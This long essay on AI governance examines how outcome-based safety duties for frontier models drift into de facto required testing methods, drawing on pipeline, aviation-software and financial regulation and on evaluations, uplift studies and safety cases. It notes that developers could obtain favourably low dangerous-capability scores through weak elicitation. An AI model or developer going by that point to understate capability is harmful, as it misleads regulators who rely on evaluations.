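# Why outcome-based AI safety rules turn into required methods

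## Outcome duties, required methods and what lies between them

Outcome-based regulation of AI safety sets a result that a developer must reach and lets the developer choose how to reach it. For example, an outcome duty might require a company to keep the risk of a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a weapon that a model helped someone build, at an acceptable level. A legislature could instead impose a method prescription, which would require the company to run a particular test by a particular protocol before each release. A company that thought the test was worthless could drop it under an outcome duty but would still have to run it under a method prescription.

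The legal difference between outcome duties and required methods is large, but it can shrink in practice. Regulators publish advice on how to comply, auditors come to expect certain tests, official forms have boxes for certain results, and some laws shield companies that follow a named standard. A developer may then be legally free to choose its method but have hardly any real choice. Some people think this drift toward required methods is unavoidable, some would welcome it, and others think good drafting can prevent it. The duties in dispute fall on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models.

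There are reasons to let developers choose how to meet safety requirements. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a proposal for British AI law, recommends requirements for frontier developers "without being too prescriptive about how they should be met", along with a regulator that can adapt its rules before they become rigid. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed rules will often fail to achieve their purpose because AI varies enormously and changes fast, and regulators know less about it than developers do. Their example is a ban on racial variables in AI models, which may not stop discrimination because a model can pick up the same pattern from zip codes.

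### Four kinds of rule

The best guide to the rules between these two extremes comes from outside AI. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018, Special Report 324) covers pipelines, offshore drilling and similar industries, where accidents are rare but severe. The board is part of the US National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science and engineering. Its committee found that people used "prescriptive" and "performance-based" too loosely to compare rules sensibly. It instead classified rules by whether they require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they target one contributor to the problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro).

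The two questions give four cells. The industrial examples below come from *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the chapter of the National Academies report that sets out the scheme.

| Type | What the rule commands | Industrial example | Illustrative AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | A specific action against one source of risk | Install a particular type of valve | Before release, put a named set of virology questions to the model, ten attempts per question |
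| Micro-ends | A specific result at one point on the path to harm | Limit sulfur dioxide emissions to certain levels | Ensure that the model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with weapons |
| Macro-means | Planning and management aimed at the whole problem | Establish and execute a safety management program | Write, publish and follow a plan for finding and controlling catastrophic risks |
| Macro-ends | Avoidance of the ultimate harm, by any means | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards | Keep catastrophic risk acceptable |

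The cells are harder to separate for AI than for valves. To measure a model's refusal rate, someone has to choose the requests, send them and judge the replies, rather than just read a gauge, so a micro-ends rule about a model tends to include a test. Coglianese and Crum think an AI-assisted car brake can easily be held to the ordinary test for brakes, but they expect performance tests to work less well for general-purpose models because people use them for so many things.

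Under rules in the macro-ends cell, as the Transportation Research Board describes them, a company faces consequences when a harmful event occurs, as when an operator pays for an oil spill. A duty to keep a *risk* acceptable fits this pattern less well, because a developer could run an intolerable risk for years without an accident. A regulator who wants to step in before an accident needs evidence about the risk, and somebody has to decide what evidence counts. The board also doubts that liability after the fact is enough on its own for catastrophes, since managers may discount a remote loss and a bankrupt company cannot pay for a large one. It sees this as a reason for regulators to add rules of the other types.

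### Management duties under an outcome label

Many rules that people call outcome-based or performance-based belong in the macro-means cell. They are management duties, which require a company to plan, document and follow its own process for controlling a risk. The US pipeline regulator, for instance, calls its integrity management rules "performance-based." These rules require operators to run programs for finding, ranking and repairing defects in their pipes. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* argues that rules like these demand no particular level of performance. It suggests that the mislabeling may arise because management duties and outcome duties both leave companies room to choose.

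Rules differ in the kinds of choices they leave to companies, though. A company under a management duty can choose its valves and tests, but it can't replace the planning with something it believes would work better. As the National Academies point out, this makes the duty prescriptive in the everyday sense of the word.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) draw the distinction by timing. A rule can apply when a company plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the world, and a management duty applies at the planning stage. Their clearest case is American food safety. A meat plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and correct any breach. The plant chooses the limits and the technology, but it must go through this process.

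AI law has followed the same pattern. Coglianese and Crum see it in Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management over the whole life of a high-risk AI system. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, likewise asks developers of the most capable models to write and follow a safety framework. The AI Act also has narrower rules, including one on the statistical properties of training data and outright bans on certain uses.

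Such mixtures are normal. Coglianese (2019) noted in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a slide presentation of the pipeline report, that regulators in every case study used all the types of rule, including detailed technical ones. The North Sea regulators are known for broad, flexible duties, yet their rules were about as dense as those in the United States. A regime's reputation for flexibility is therefore poor evidence of how much choice a company has.

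Under a management duty, drift starts when the regulator will accept a risk plan only if it includes a particular test. Asking to see the plan is not drift, because the law requires one.

### What there is to prescribe

Most of these tests are evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Testers might ask a model about laboratory work to find out what it knows, or leave it alone with a task and an easy way to cheat to see how it behaves. They might also attack its safeguards, which is called red-teaming.

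Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task on the first try may succeed with a search tool, a better prompt, fifty more attempts or extra training on similar tasks (fine-tuning). So a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers made too little effort. If a rule specifies the test questions but not the elicitation, a company could get a favorably low score by making little effort.

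An uplift study instead measures how much the model helps a person. Typically, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. One group can use the internet, and the other can use both the internet and the model. The difference between their results is the uplift. It depends on whether the volunteers are novices or trained biologists, how long they have, and how closely a harmless practice task resembles the dangerous one.

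A regulator could specify each of these choices or leave it open, and a duty to "assess the risk of biological misuse" specifies almost none of them.

### How a method becomes expected

A method can become the expected one without any legislature naming it. The most familiar way this happens is through guidance, which is an agency's official statements about how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. In principle, guidance does not bind companies. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo's interview study of American agencies, cites estimates that an agency's guidance has twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations.

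In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on one such expansion. A 1992 regulation required certain air-pollution permits to include "periodic monitoring" good enough to yield reliable data. In 1998 the agency issued nineteen pages of guidance on what those words required, which among other things ruled out relying on a one-time test. The agency had not followed the public comment procedure that a regulation needs, and it argued that the guidance bound nobody. The court held that a document is "for all practical purposes" binding if an agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state authorities to believe that permits will be rejected unless they comply with it.

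Guidance does not always have this effect. American regulators published non-binding guides to the food-safety plans described above, but Coglianese and Lazer report that the rules themselves still left companies substantial latitude. The rules, they report, gave examples of hazards and responses without requiring any particular action.

Auditors' expectations are harder to see because they are often unwritten. An auditor who checks a management duty must decide what an adequate plan contains. The Transportation Research Board found that many pipeline and offshore inspectors had learned to inspect using checklists and struggled to audit whole programs. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and when it introduced a management duty, it required operators to hire independent auditors. The board does not report that these auditors turned their preferred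 methods into requirements, but this could happen in AI. If auditors expected to see an uplift study, a developer without one would have to explain why.

A reporting template is an official form that sets what a company must disclose and in what format. The National Academies classify disclosure rules by purpose. A rule meant to inform consumers is a micro-means rule, while one meant to make managers face a risk is closer to a management duty. AI developers already publish model cards, short documents with basic facts about a model. Coglianese and Crum leave open whether the law should require them, and in what form. The form matters because a box marked "safety testing" lets a developer choose its tests, while one marked "score on test X, with and without fine-tuning" is close to an order to run test X.

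A safe harbor rewards a company for following a named standard or practice, either by protecting it from liability or by presuming that it complies. Under a long-standing version in European product law, private bodies draft technical standards at the European Commission's request, and a product that meets them is presumed to conform to the law. The standards are formally voluntary. But according to Verfassungsblog (2024), which summarizes a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, some of them, such as those for toy safety, often become mandatory in practice because the presumption is valuable and the alternatives are expensive or missing.

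### When a method is required in fact

A de facto method prescription is a method that no law requires but that companies cannot in practice avoid. Popularity is not enough to make a method one, or every good idea that spread through an industry would qualify. A workable test has three conditions:

1. The method is identifiable. An outsider could say what using it involves and tell whether a company has done so.
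2. Departing from it carries a cost or a burden of proof.
3. Most companies adopt it for that reason.

How much a company suffers for departing from guidance has to be shown case by case. Parrillo interviewed 135 people across eight regulatory fields and found that the pressure to follow guidance was sometimes overwhelming. It was strong where companies needed an agency's approval in advance or dealt with the agency constantly, while some companies in other fields felt little pressure. He also found that the pressure rarely came from officials who meant to coerce, which is why the test does not consider intent.

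Like cost, the burden of proof can favor a particular method. Some rules name a method and add an equivalence clause, which accepts an alternative that achieves the same objective. The Transportation Research Board asks whether the company or the government must prove equivalence. If the company must, the named method keeps an advantage, which could be large where proof requires an expensive study with an uncertain result.

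Motive is the hardest condition to establish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. That is a recognizable practice with a fair number of adopters, but the count doesn't show whether the companies feared a regulator, thought a policy was a good idea, or copied a rival. Better evidence of motive would be a jump in adoption just after new guidance, or a company that kept running a test its own staff considered useless.

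A case from car regulation meets all three conditions without any of the four channels. In 2007, as the Transportation Research Board recounts, the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted level of one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90 percent. The rule named no technology, but its limit was so strict that most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters, since nothing else then available could meet it. Unlike companies under a true method prescription, however, they could switch to a better device if someone invented one, without asking the agency for a waiver or a new rule.

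### Degrees of specificity

"Requiring a method" can mean very different things, and the claim that outcome duties drift toward required methods is much stronger in some senses than in others. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

- **A required process.** The developer must assess misuse risk before release and record how it did so.
- **A required reporting format.** The developer must present its findings under set headings, for instance with a section on elicitation.
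- **A family of methods.** The developer must do some red-teaming, or some kind of uplift study, and designs it itself.
- **A single named test.** The developer must use this question set, this number of attempts and this scoring.

The Transportation Research Board similarly distinguishes a rule that calls for "monitoring technology" from one that calls for a specific type of sensor. It also shows that a regime can become more prescriptive over time. The US pipeline regulator first let operators customize their integrity programs, and has since added more prescription, partly because operators found the requirements ambiguous. By contrast, the British and Norwegian offshore regulators deliberately kept detail out of the management duties they set, for fear that operators who received too much direction would stop taking responsibility for safety themselves.

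Anyone citing evidence of drift should therefore say how much drift it shows. If every frontier developer writes a risk plan, that shows little, because management duties explicitly require plans. A shared reporting format shows somewhat more, though developers can report quite different tests under the same headings. If most developers ran the same virology test with the same scoring, mainly because omitting it would mean a long argument with a regulator, an outcome duty would have fully turned into a required method.

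## The argument that the drift cannot be avoided

The case for calling the drift unavoidable does not depend on power-hungry regulators or lazy companies. It starts from the rarity of catastrophes and has four steps:

1. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to observe directly whether a developer has kept the risk of one acceptably low.
2. The developer must therefore show compliance with substitute evidence, such as test results.
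3. Someone must decide which substitute evidence is enough.
4. Once other developers learn of that decision, they copy the evidence that satisfied it.

If every step holds, an outcome duty will end up requiring a method that no legislature chose. The steps about deciding and copying are easier to dispute than those about rarity and evidence, because they depend on how regulators, advisers and companies behave rather than on statistics and engineering.

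### Counting years without a catastrophe

Suppose a law required each frontier model to have a yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. The most direct proof would be a track record, measured in system-years (one model in service for one year). If the yearly risk is p and the years are independent, the chance of n system-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent. For large n, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

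Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, warns that a treatment with zero observed events is not necessarily harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how hard the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 requires an n of 30,000 system-years, which would take 600 years with fifty frontier models in service at any time. A record of 100 event-free system-years, such as twenty models over five years, would rule out only yearly risks above about 3 percent, even if the true risk were far lower.

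Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that every system-year carries the same risk and that results from different years are independent. Developers often replace a model within a year, and in the meantime they connect it to new tools and change its safeguards. A year without failures in the old version is therefore limited evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same difficulty with ordinary programs. Even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

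A trick that gets past the safeguards of one copy of a model will probably work on the other copies, so a million copies do not amount to a million independent trials. Models from different companies may share weaknesses too. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Running the programs side by side made failures rarer, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team.

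They also calculated that an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t hours without a failure should give only even odds to another t hours without one. The observer would therefore have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds to another billion without a failure. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours but wants to expect a million without a failure must more or less believe in the million before testing, so nearly all of that confidence comes from something other than the record.

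Some of the risk is easier to measure than this suggests. Engineers estimate the probability of some very rare failures by splitting them into steps that are each fairly common. If an event requires four things to happen in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is 1 in 10,000, yet testers can estimate each step from a modest number of trials. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts this technique to AI and learns the intermediate steps from data, whereas an expert previously had to define them by hand. One intended use is to estimate how likely a chatbot is to violate its safety policy on any one turn when a given fraction of its users are hostile.

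This reply works well for failures of the model itself but less well for catastrophes, which also depend on what people do with the model's output. Someone still has to estimate what fraction of users are hostile.

### From a missing proof to an accepted substitute

The closest precedent is aircraft software. Some safety-critical equipment on civil aircraft must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a thirty-year life, according to a calculation Littlewood and Strigini cite. Nobody can test software for long enough to demonstrate such a low probability, so certifiers relied on a document called DO-178B. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at their paper from twenty years earlier, repeats their summary of the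 document's logic: because nobody can prove the required probability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted." They add that some people called this summary a caricature.

They predicted that the pattern would spread to other industries, and report that it did. A common approach is to prescribe stricter working practices for more critical software, as the industrial standard IEC 61508 does. Yet the people who depend on that standard still did not agree on how reliable a system would be if its makers followed the recommended practices. Companies were therefore following a method without anyone having established how it affected reliability.

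A duty that specifies only an outcome is also structurally incomplete. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, use an earlier author's division of a performance standard into three essential parts: a requirement that states the aim in words, a criterion that puts a number on it, and a test that determines whether a company has met the number. One of them often heard at the US Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." A duty to keep catastrophic risk acceptable is not much more specific. It contains a requirement, but someone still has to supply the criterion and the test.

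For frontier AI, developers currently do much of this themselves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software set out how much assurance a given level of risk requires, and that frontier AI has no such standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper examines a fragment of a safety case arguing that a model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, a reader had to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

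Barrett and colleagues suspect that near-certainty would be very hard to reach, especially in judgments about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case. Several independent arguments for the same claim might give more confidence than a single chain of argument. But if they are right about the difficulty, a regulator who waits for near-certainty will wait indefinitely, so at some point an official has to say that the evidence is good enough. Barrett and colleagues also recommend standard guidelines on how developers should assess confidence, which would give the industry one more common method.

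An official choice of this kind can last despite known flaws, as it has in drug regulation. Some side effects are discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favors using the rule of three to estimate how common these effects are, and advises companies not to use the rate at which people report them. The rule of three can make some effects look more common than they are.

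### Why the decision spreads

Most of the evidence that broad duties become more detailed comes from outside AI. In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a paper for the British government finished in 2015, Decker (2018) reviewed outcome duties, which he calls goals-based regulation. He found that regulators rarely rely on goals alone. They supplement them with guidance, safe harbors, earlier decisions and statements of best practice. He reports that some scholars think goals-based and rules-based regulation inevitably converge, and that officials who enforce vague goals have turned them into rules to a surprising degree.

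A regulator may give up its own discretion because using it takes time and training. Decker explains that to enforce a broad goal, inspectors have to investigate each company's circumstances, and the agency has to train them to make those judgments. A short-staffed office can save a lot of work by deciding a question once for all companies.

Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes how this happens without any published rule. The London Stock Exchange's rules for AIM, its market for smaller companies, set no minimum for the share of a company's stock that the public must be able to buy, but the exchange used a rule of thumb of at least 10 percent. Black thinks such rules of thumb develop partly because they spare supervisors from thinking through every case and partly because they keep decisions consistent. Consistency would matter in AI as well, since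 a developer whose evidence the regulator rejected would complain if a rival's similar evidence had passed.

Auditors have an even stronger need for something definite. An auditor has to sign a statement that a company has complied, and may have to defend it later, but cannot measure anything against the word "acceptable." A published framework solves the problem. Black recounts how one such framework, COSO, grew out of a US congressional inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting. Consultants adapted it and sold it so widely that it became the defining method of risk management for companies and public bodies.

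Lawyers prefer precedent for a similar reason. Black observes that under a broad principle they have to judge what will count as compliance, and that in some organizations they take the blame if they judge wrongly. Recommending what the regulator accepted last time is safer for them. Decker gives an example in which lawyers were themselves the regulated industry. In 2011 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales replaced many detailed rules with required outcomes and added non-binding examples of behavior that might achieve them. Some solicitors treated the examples as rules. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, issued guidance on the risks of departing from the examples and said that doing so might make a negligence claim more likely.

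Companies have their own reasons to copy. Black describes a compliance paradox in which broad principles give companies freedom, but companies that do not know what an enforcer will accept behave cautiously, and often alike. Her main case is Treating Customers Fairly, an initiative that let firms design their own systems for meeting six goals set by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. Consultants carried practices from one client to the next and, by some accounts, prompted firms to try to outdo each other with expensive compliance systems. Decker found that consultants also did well in workplace safety, where a 2011 review received complaints that small businesses were paying for advice that the law did not require and that did little or nothing for safety.

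Black thinks companies can converge on the same practices even when the regulator accepts many different ones and nobody mistakes guidance for law. If she is right, an AI regulator's willingness to accept different methods would not be enough to stop the drift. But she had no detailed research on how firms had carried out Treating Customers Fairly, and she offered the consultants' influence there as a reasonable inference. Decker likewise found little systematic evidence comparing goals with rules. The motives are plausible and the cases are real, but neither author measured how often a broad duty turns into a single method.

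### The price of choosing another method

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. An example with a hypothetical company shows how much pressure this could create. All its numbers are invented except the 3 percent ceiling.

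A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Official guidance names a method for assessing biological risk, but the developer prefers its own. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the Commission would find it in breach and impose the maximum fine if it used its own method, and a 2 percent chance if it used the named one. Its expected fine is €60 million with its own method and €12 million with the named one. To be chosen, its own method must therefore be worth at least €48 million more to the company, perhaps because it is cheaper or allows an earlier release.

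The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Fine | Chance of a fine, own method | Chance of a fine, named method | Extra value the alternative needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €600 million | 10% | 2% | €48 million |
| Small fine | €30 million | 10% | 2% | €2.4 million |
| Rare enforcement | €600 million | 1% | 0.2% | €4.8 million |
| Small fine and rare enforcement | €30 million | 1% | 0.2% | €0.24 million |
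| Named method gives little protection | €600 million | 10% | 9% | €6 million |

If fines are small and rare, the pressure almost disappears. A developer of this size would hardly change its safety testing to save €240,000. The pressure is also weak if the named method does little to protect a company, even if the fine is large.

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can restrict access to the European market. If a finding of breach delayed a product and cost the company €1 billion in profit, the same eight-point difference in probability would add €80 million to the €48 million. The example also assumes that the company cares only about average losses, but a cautious board would pay extra to avoid a small chance of a very large loss. Because the powers are so new, developers also have little record from which to estimate the chances.

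However, the company could run both the named test, to satisfy the regulator, and its own test, to find out whether the model is dangerous. If the named test costs €3 million, running both is an easy decision, and the drift wastes €3 million at most. The drift does more harm if the named test takes up the time of the few specialists who could have run the better one, or if managers stop looking for dangers once the model passes it.

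Black argues that broad principles cannot survive under a regulator that punishes every infraction, because companies will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. The FSA tried to avoid this by confirming some industry guidance as a "shield" and promising not to use it as a "sword." Following the guidance would help protect a firm from enforcement, but departing from it would not count against the firm. The invented example suggests that this promise preserves less choice than it appears to. The shield alone could account for the whole difference between 10 and 2 percent. The company would then face the same €48 million gap even though the regulator never held the alternative against it.

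### Enough evidence and required evidence

Because catastrophes are rare, a regulator who wants to act beforehand must accept some kind of substitute evidence, but it doesn't follow that the regulator must name a method. An official who accepts one developer's uplift study has decided that the study was enough, and another developer might satisfy the same official with something quite different. An accepted method can become a required one only through copying and the difficulty of using a different one, and both vary from one regime to another.

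British workplace safety law offers at least some evidence that a named method need not drive out the others. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, issues Approved Codes of Practice, which describe ways to meet a broad duty. If prosecutors charge a company that has ignored a relevant code, the court can find it at fault unless it shows that it complied in some other way. The burden of proof falls on the company, as it does under some equivalence clauses. Yet the regulator told Decker that it had seen more innovation in compliance over time, and that good practice had kept up with technology. This is the regulator's account of its own success, so it is hardly neutral. The regulator also restricts these codes to particular circumstances, and there were 53 of them in 2011.

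Accepted methods can also develop alongside an outcome duty without replacing it. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up nearly £10 million in profit over a trading strategy that had disrupted European bond markets. The bank had broken no specific rule, and the FSA relied entirely on two broad principles about taking due care and organizing a business responsibly. By the same reasoning, a developer that passed every expected test but knew of a danger the tests did not cover could still violate a duty to keep catastrophic risk acceptable.

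Some of the movement is also away from detail. Decker found that pure rule-based regimes are as rare as pure goal-based ones, because enforcers add exceptions and qualifications to precise rules. He describes movement toward the middle from both ends.

A regulator might also accept a form of argument without choosing a test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), one of several recent works that apply safety cases to frontier AI, describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. The developer would choose its evidence and explain why that evidence supports the claim, and the regulator would judge the reasoning. Other developers would probably copy a successful safety case, but they might copy only its structure and use different tests, so that the reporting format would become required rather than any single test. But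 judging an unfamiliar argument takes expert staff, and regulators settle on fixed answers partly because they lack staff.

Littlewood and Strigini would reject the argument that regulators must accept a substitute when nobody can prove a system is safe. They think a regulator could refuse to allow such a system, or could openly set a less demanding target and treat the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. They complain that some people used their work to defend the aviation standard, arguing that no better proof was possible. They also found that what can be proved changes over time. By 2011, cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, and the main doubt was then whether the test equipment could be trusted. They warn against a retreat into "compliance-based schemes" that give companies little reason to learn.

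Black thinks trust between the regulator and the companies is the way to avoid this drift, because firms that expect fair treatment can risk trying something new. But principles can help to build trust and yet work only where some trust already exists, which she calls the ultimate paradox. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) later traced how the approach lost favor in financial regulation. A new AI regulator has had little time to build trust with the companies it regulates.

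How far these lessons apply to frontier AI is uncertain. In Decker's cases, most complaints about vague duties came from small businesses without in-house experts. Frontier developers employ many of the world's leading specialists in testing models and are better able to defend an unusual method. But the financial institutions in Black's account were also well resourced, and they still bought similar systems. The frontier industry is also small, so the first few submissions that a regulator accepts could influence every other developer. If those submissions all contained the same virology test, later developers would have good reason to run it. They would have more choice if the submissions relied on three quite different kinds of evidence and the regulator published its reasons for accepting each, because they could then copy any of the three.

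## The argument that rules should become more specific as knowledge grows

Some people think regulation is working as it should when broad duties turn into required methods. A legislature begins with a broad duty because nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work. As researchers find out, officials write the answers into guidance, standards and eventually law. A regulator that still asked only for "acceptable" risk after ten years of good research would be wasting most of what people had learned.

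*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter revised in August 2025, makes this case for frontier AI. Four of its five authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization that has since published two reports recommending more detailed expectations for biological risk. The chapter calls broad requirements principles, such as "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and specific ones rules, such as an order to evaluate a model by a published protocol. Its principles include both outcome duties and management duties, because it sorts requirements only by how specific they are.

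Schuett and colleagues want officials to add detail on purpose, once the evidence supports it, and they warn against too much detail even in voluntary standards. They would have reason to object if auditors began to insist on a weak virology test because the first developer they audited had happened to run it, since nobody with the right expertise would have decided that the test was good enough.

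### Deciding how specific a rule should be

Schuett and colleagues ask, for each requirement, how specific it should be at most and who should write the details. They think it is too crude to ask how specific a whole regime should be, because a single law can be strict about paperwork and flexible about testing.

How specific a rule should be depends mainly on knowledge. A specific rule makes sense when people understand how the harm would happen and what would reduce it. A need for legal certainty usually favors detail too. Companies' incentives also matter. If companies would use a broad duty as an excuse to do too little, the regulator has to either spell out what they must do or watch them closely.

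A legislature, a regulator or a voluntary standards body could write the detailed rules. Whoever writes them needs expertise, access to information and a quick way to revise the text. Legislation usually takes the longest to change. Standards bodies can also be slow, because many parties have to agree, and industry can dominate them. A regulator can keep some control over a standards body by deciding for itself whether compliance with a standard counts as compliance with the law.

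Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. For model evaluations, they recommended broad wording in legislation, regulation and standards alike. The broadest version would require companies to test their systems with adequate methods. A slightly narrower one would mention evaluations and red-teaming, specify what kinds of abilities to test for, and require companies to involve outsiders and consider the results when making release decisions. The most specific version would prescribe a detailed testing regime, which they thought was premature because testing was still "more art than science."

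Elicitation was a large part of the problem. The best way to draw out a model's abilities can differ a lot between models, and a developer's own staff know which techniques work on theirs. If an official wrote one procedure for all developers, it would probably measure some models well and others badly.

By contrast, they thought governments could already regulate reporting in detail. Officials know roughly what information they need, many developers already publish model cards, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. Security fell between the two. Attacks specific to AI were poorly understood, but national security experts already knew a lot about protecting valuable secrets from sophisticated thieves, and could adapt those methods to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model).

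A law could therefore specify exactly what a developer must disclose about its tests and still leave it to choose the tests.

### Seven assumptions, two years later

For the regime as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments start by requiring developers to follow broad principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Close oversight might mean demanding a safety case before each release, or even stationing regulators permanently in developers' offices. They thought the regime should probably move from principles toward rules as good practices emerged and regulators became more capable.

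The advice rests on seven assumptions:

1. People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.
2. Many safety practices are still new.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
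7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If one or more of these is wrong, they say, a regime with more rules might be better.

The assumption about regulators' expertise and information has weakened since 2024. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* describes a British government report based on two years of structured testing in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other fields. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that an EU agency was testing two frontier models directly by September 2026. SecureBio (2026), which tests models for biological dangers, announced that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations.

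The improvement is uneven. One of the two models came from a company that had spent months negotiating access with the EU agency. TNW describes the agency as not large for such a demanding job. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* still calls expertise and staffing in key institutions "uncomfortably scarce," and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace of the AI Act's enforcement and the resources devoted to it.

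Safety practices are also more established than they were. SecureBio now follows written principles for every model assessment, which expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such work also weakens the third assumption, since outsiders are designing important tests. But outsiders can't elicit a model's full ability without good access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

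The risks are still changing fast. In the British tests, the success rate on apprentice-level cyberattack tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. There is also no obvious reason to think competition now pushes developers harder toward safety. So the case for adding some detail to the rules is stronger than it was, mostly because regulators know more, but the case against requiring a single test mostly still holds.

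### Making results comparable

GovAI's newer work concerns biological misuse, where developers have several years of testing experience. Its *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, starts from the discretion the Code of Practice gives developers over how to evaluate, document and report these risks. It finds that developers' evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

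The choice of baseline can greatly change the uplift a developer reports. Suppose 40 percent of volunteers can plan a laboratory procedure correctly with the internet and a new model, compared with 35 percent with the internet and last year's model and 20 percent with the internet alone. The developer could truthfully report an uplift of 5 percentage points over last year's model or 20 over the internet alone. An official who compared this developer's 5 with a rival's 20 could easily misjudge which model was more dangerous.

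Baselines are only one source of confusion. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists elicitation, safeguards and scoring among the things that can change a result even if the underlying model stays the same (NTI, 2026). NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese organization, have started a working group on the problem with experts from China, the EU, Britain and the United States.

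Refusals cause a similar problem. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score below older ones from the same family on tests of biological ability because their developers added safeguards that make them refuse risky tasks. A reader of the scores who didn't know whether the safeguards were on might think the newer models were less capable in biology.

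GovAI recommends that developers report biological uplift in a standardized format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is already a partial model for this. It sets a reporting standard, written with input from 23 experts, for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. The standard covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions, but it leaves the choice of test open. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the standard to compare reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two left out, so a developer that omitted one of these details would struggle to argue that nobody could publish it.

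One objection is that a shared format does not make different tests comparable. If one developer reports a quiz and another reports a laboratory exercise on the same form, an official still has no common scale for comparing the results. Requiring every developer to run the same test would fix this but bring back the elicitation problem.

Supporters can reply that disclosure is useful even without a common scale. In the invented example, an official who saw all three percentages would not confuse 5 percent with 20 percent, and could give a low score less weight if the developer had disclosed making little effort to elicit its model's abilities. This reply is convincing for reporting formats but does little to justify requiring a single test.

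### Thresholds with named responses

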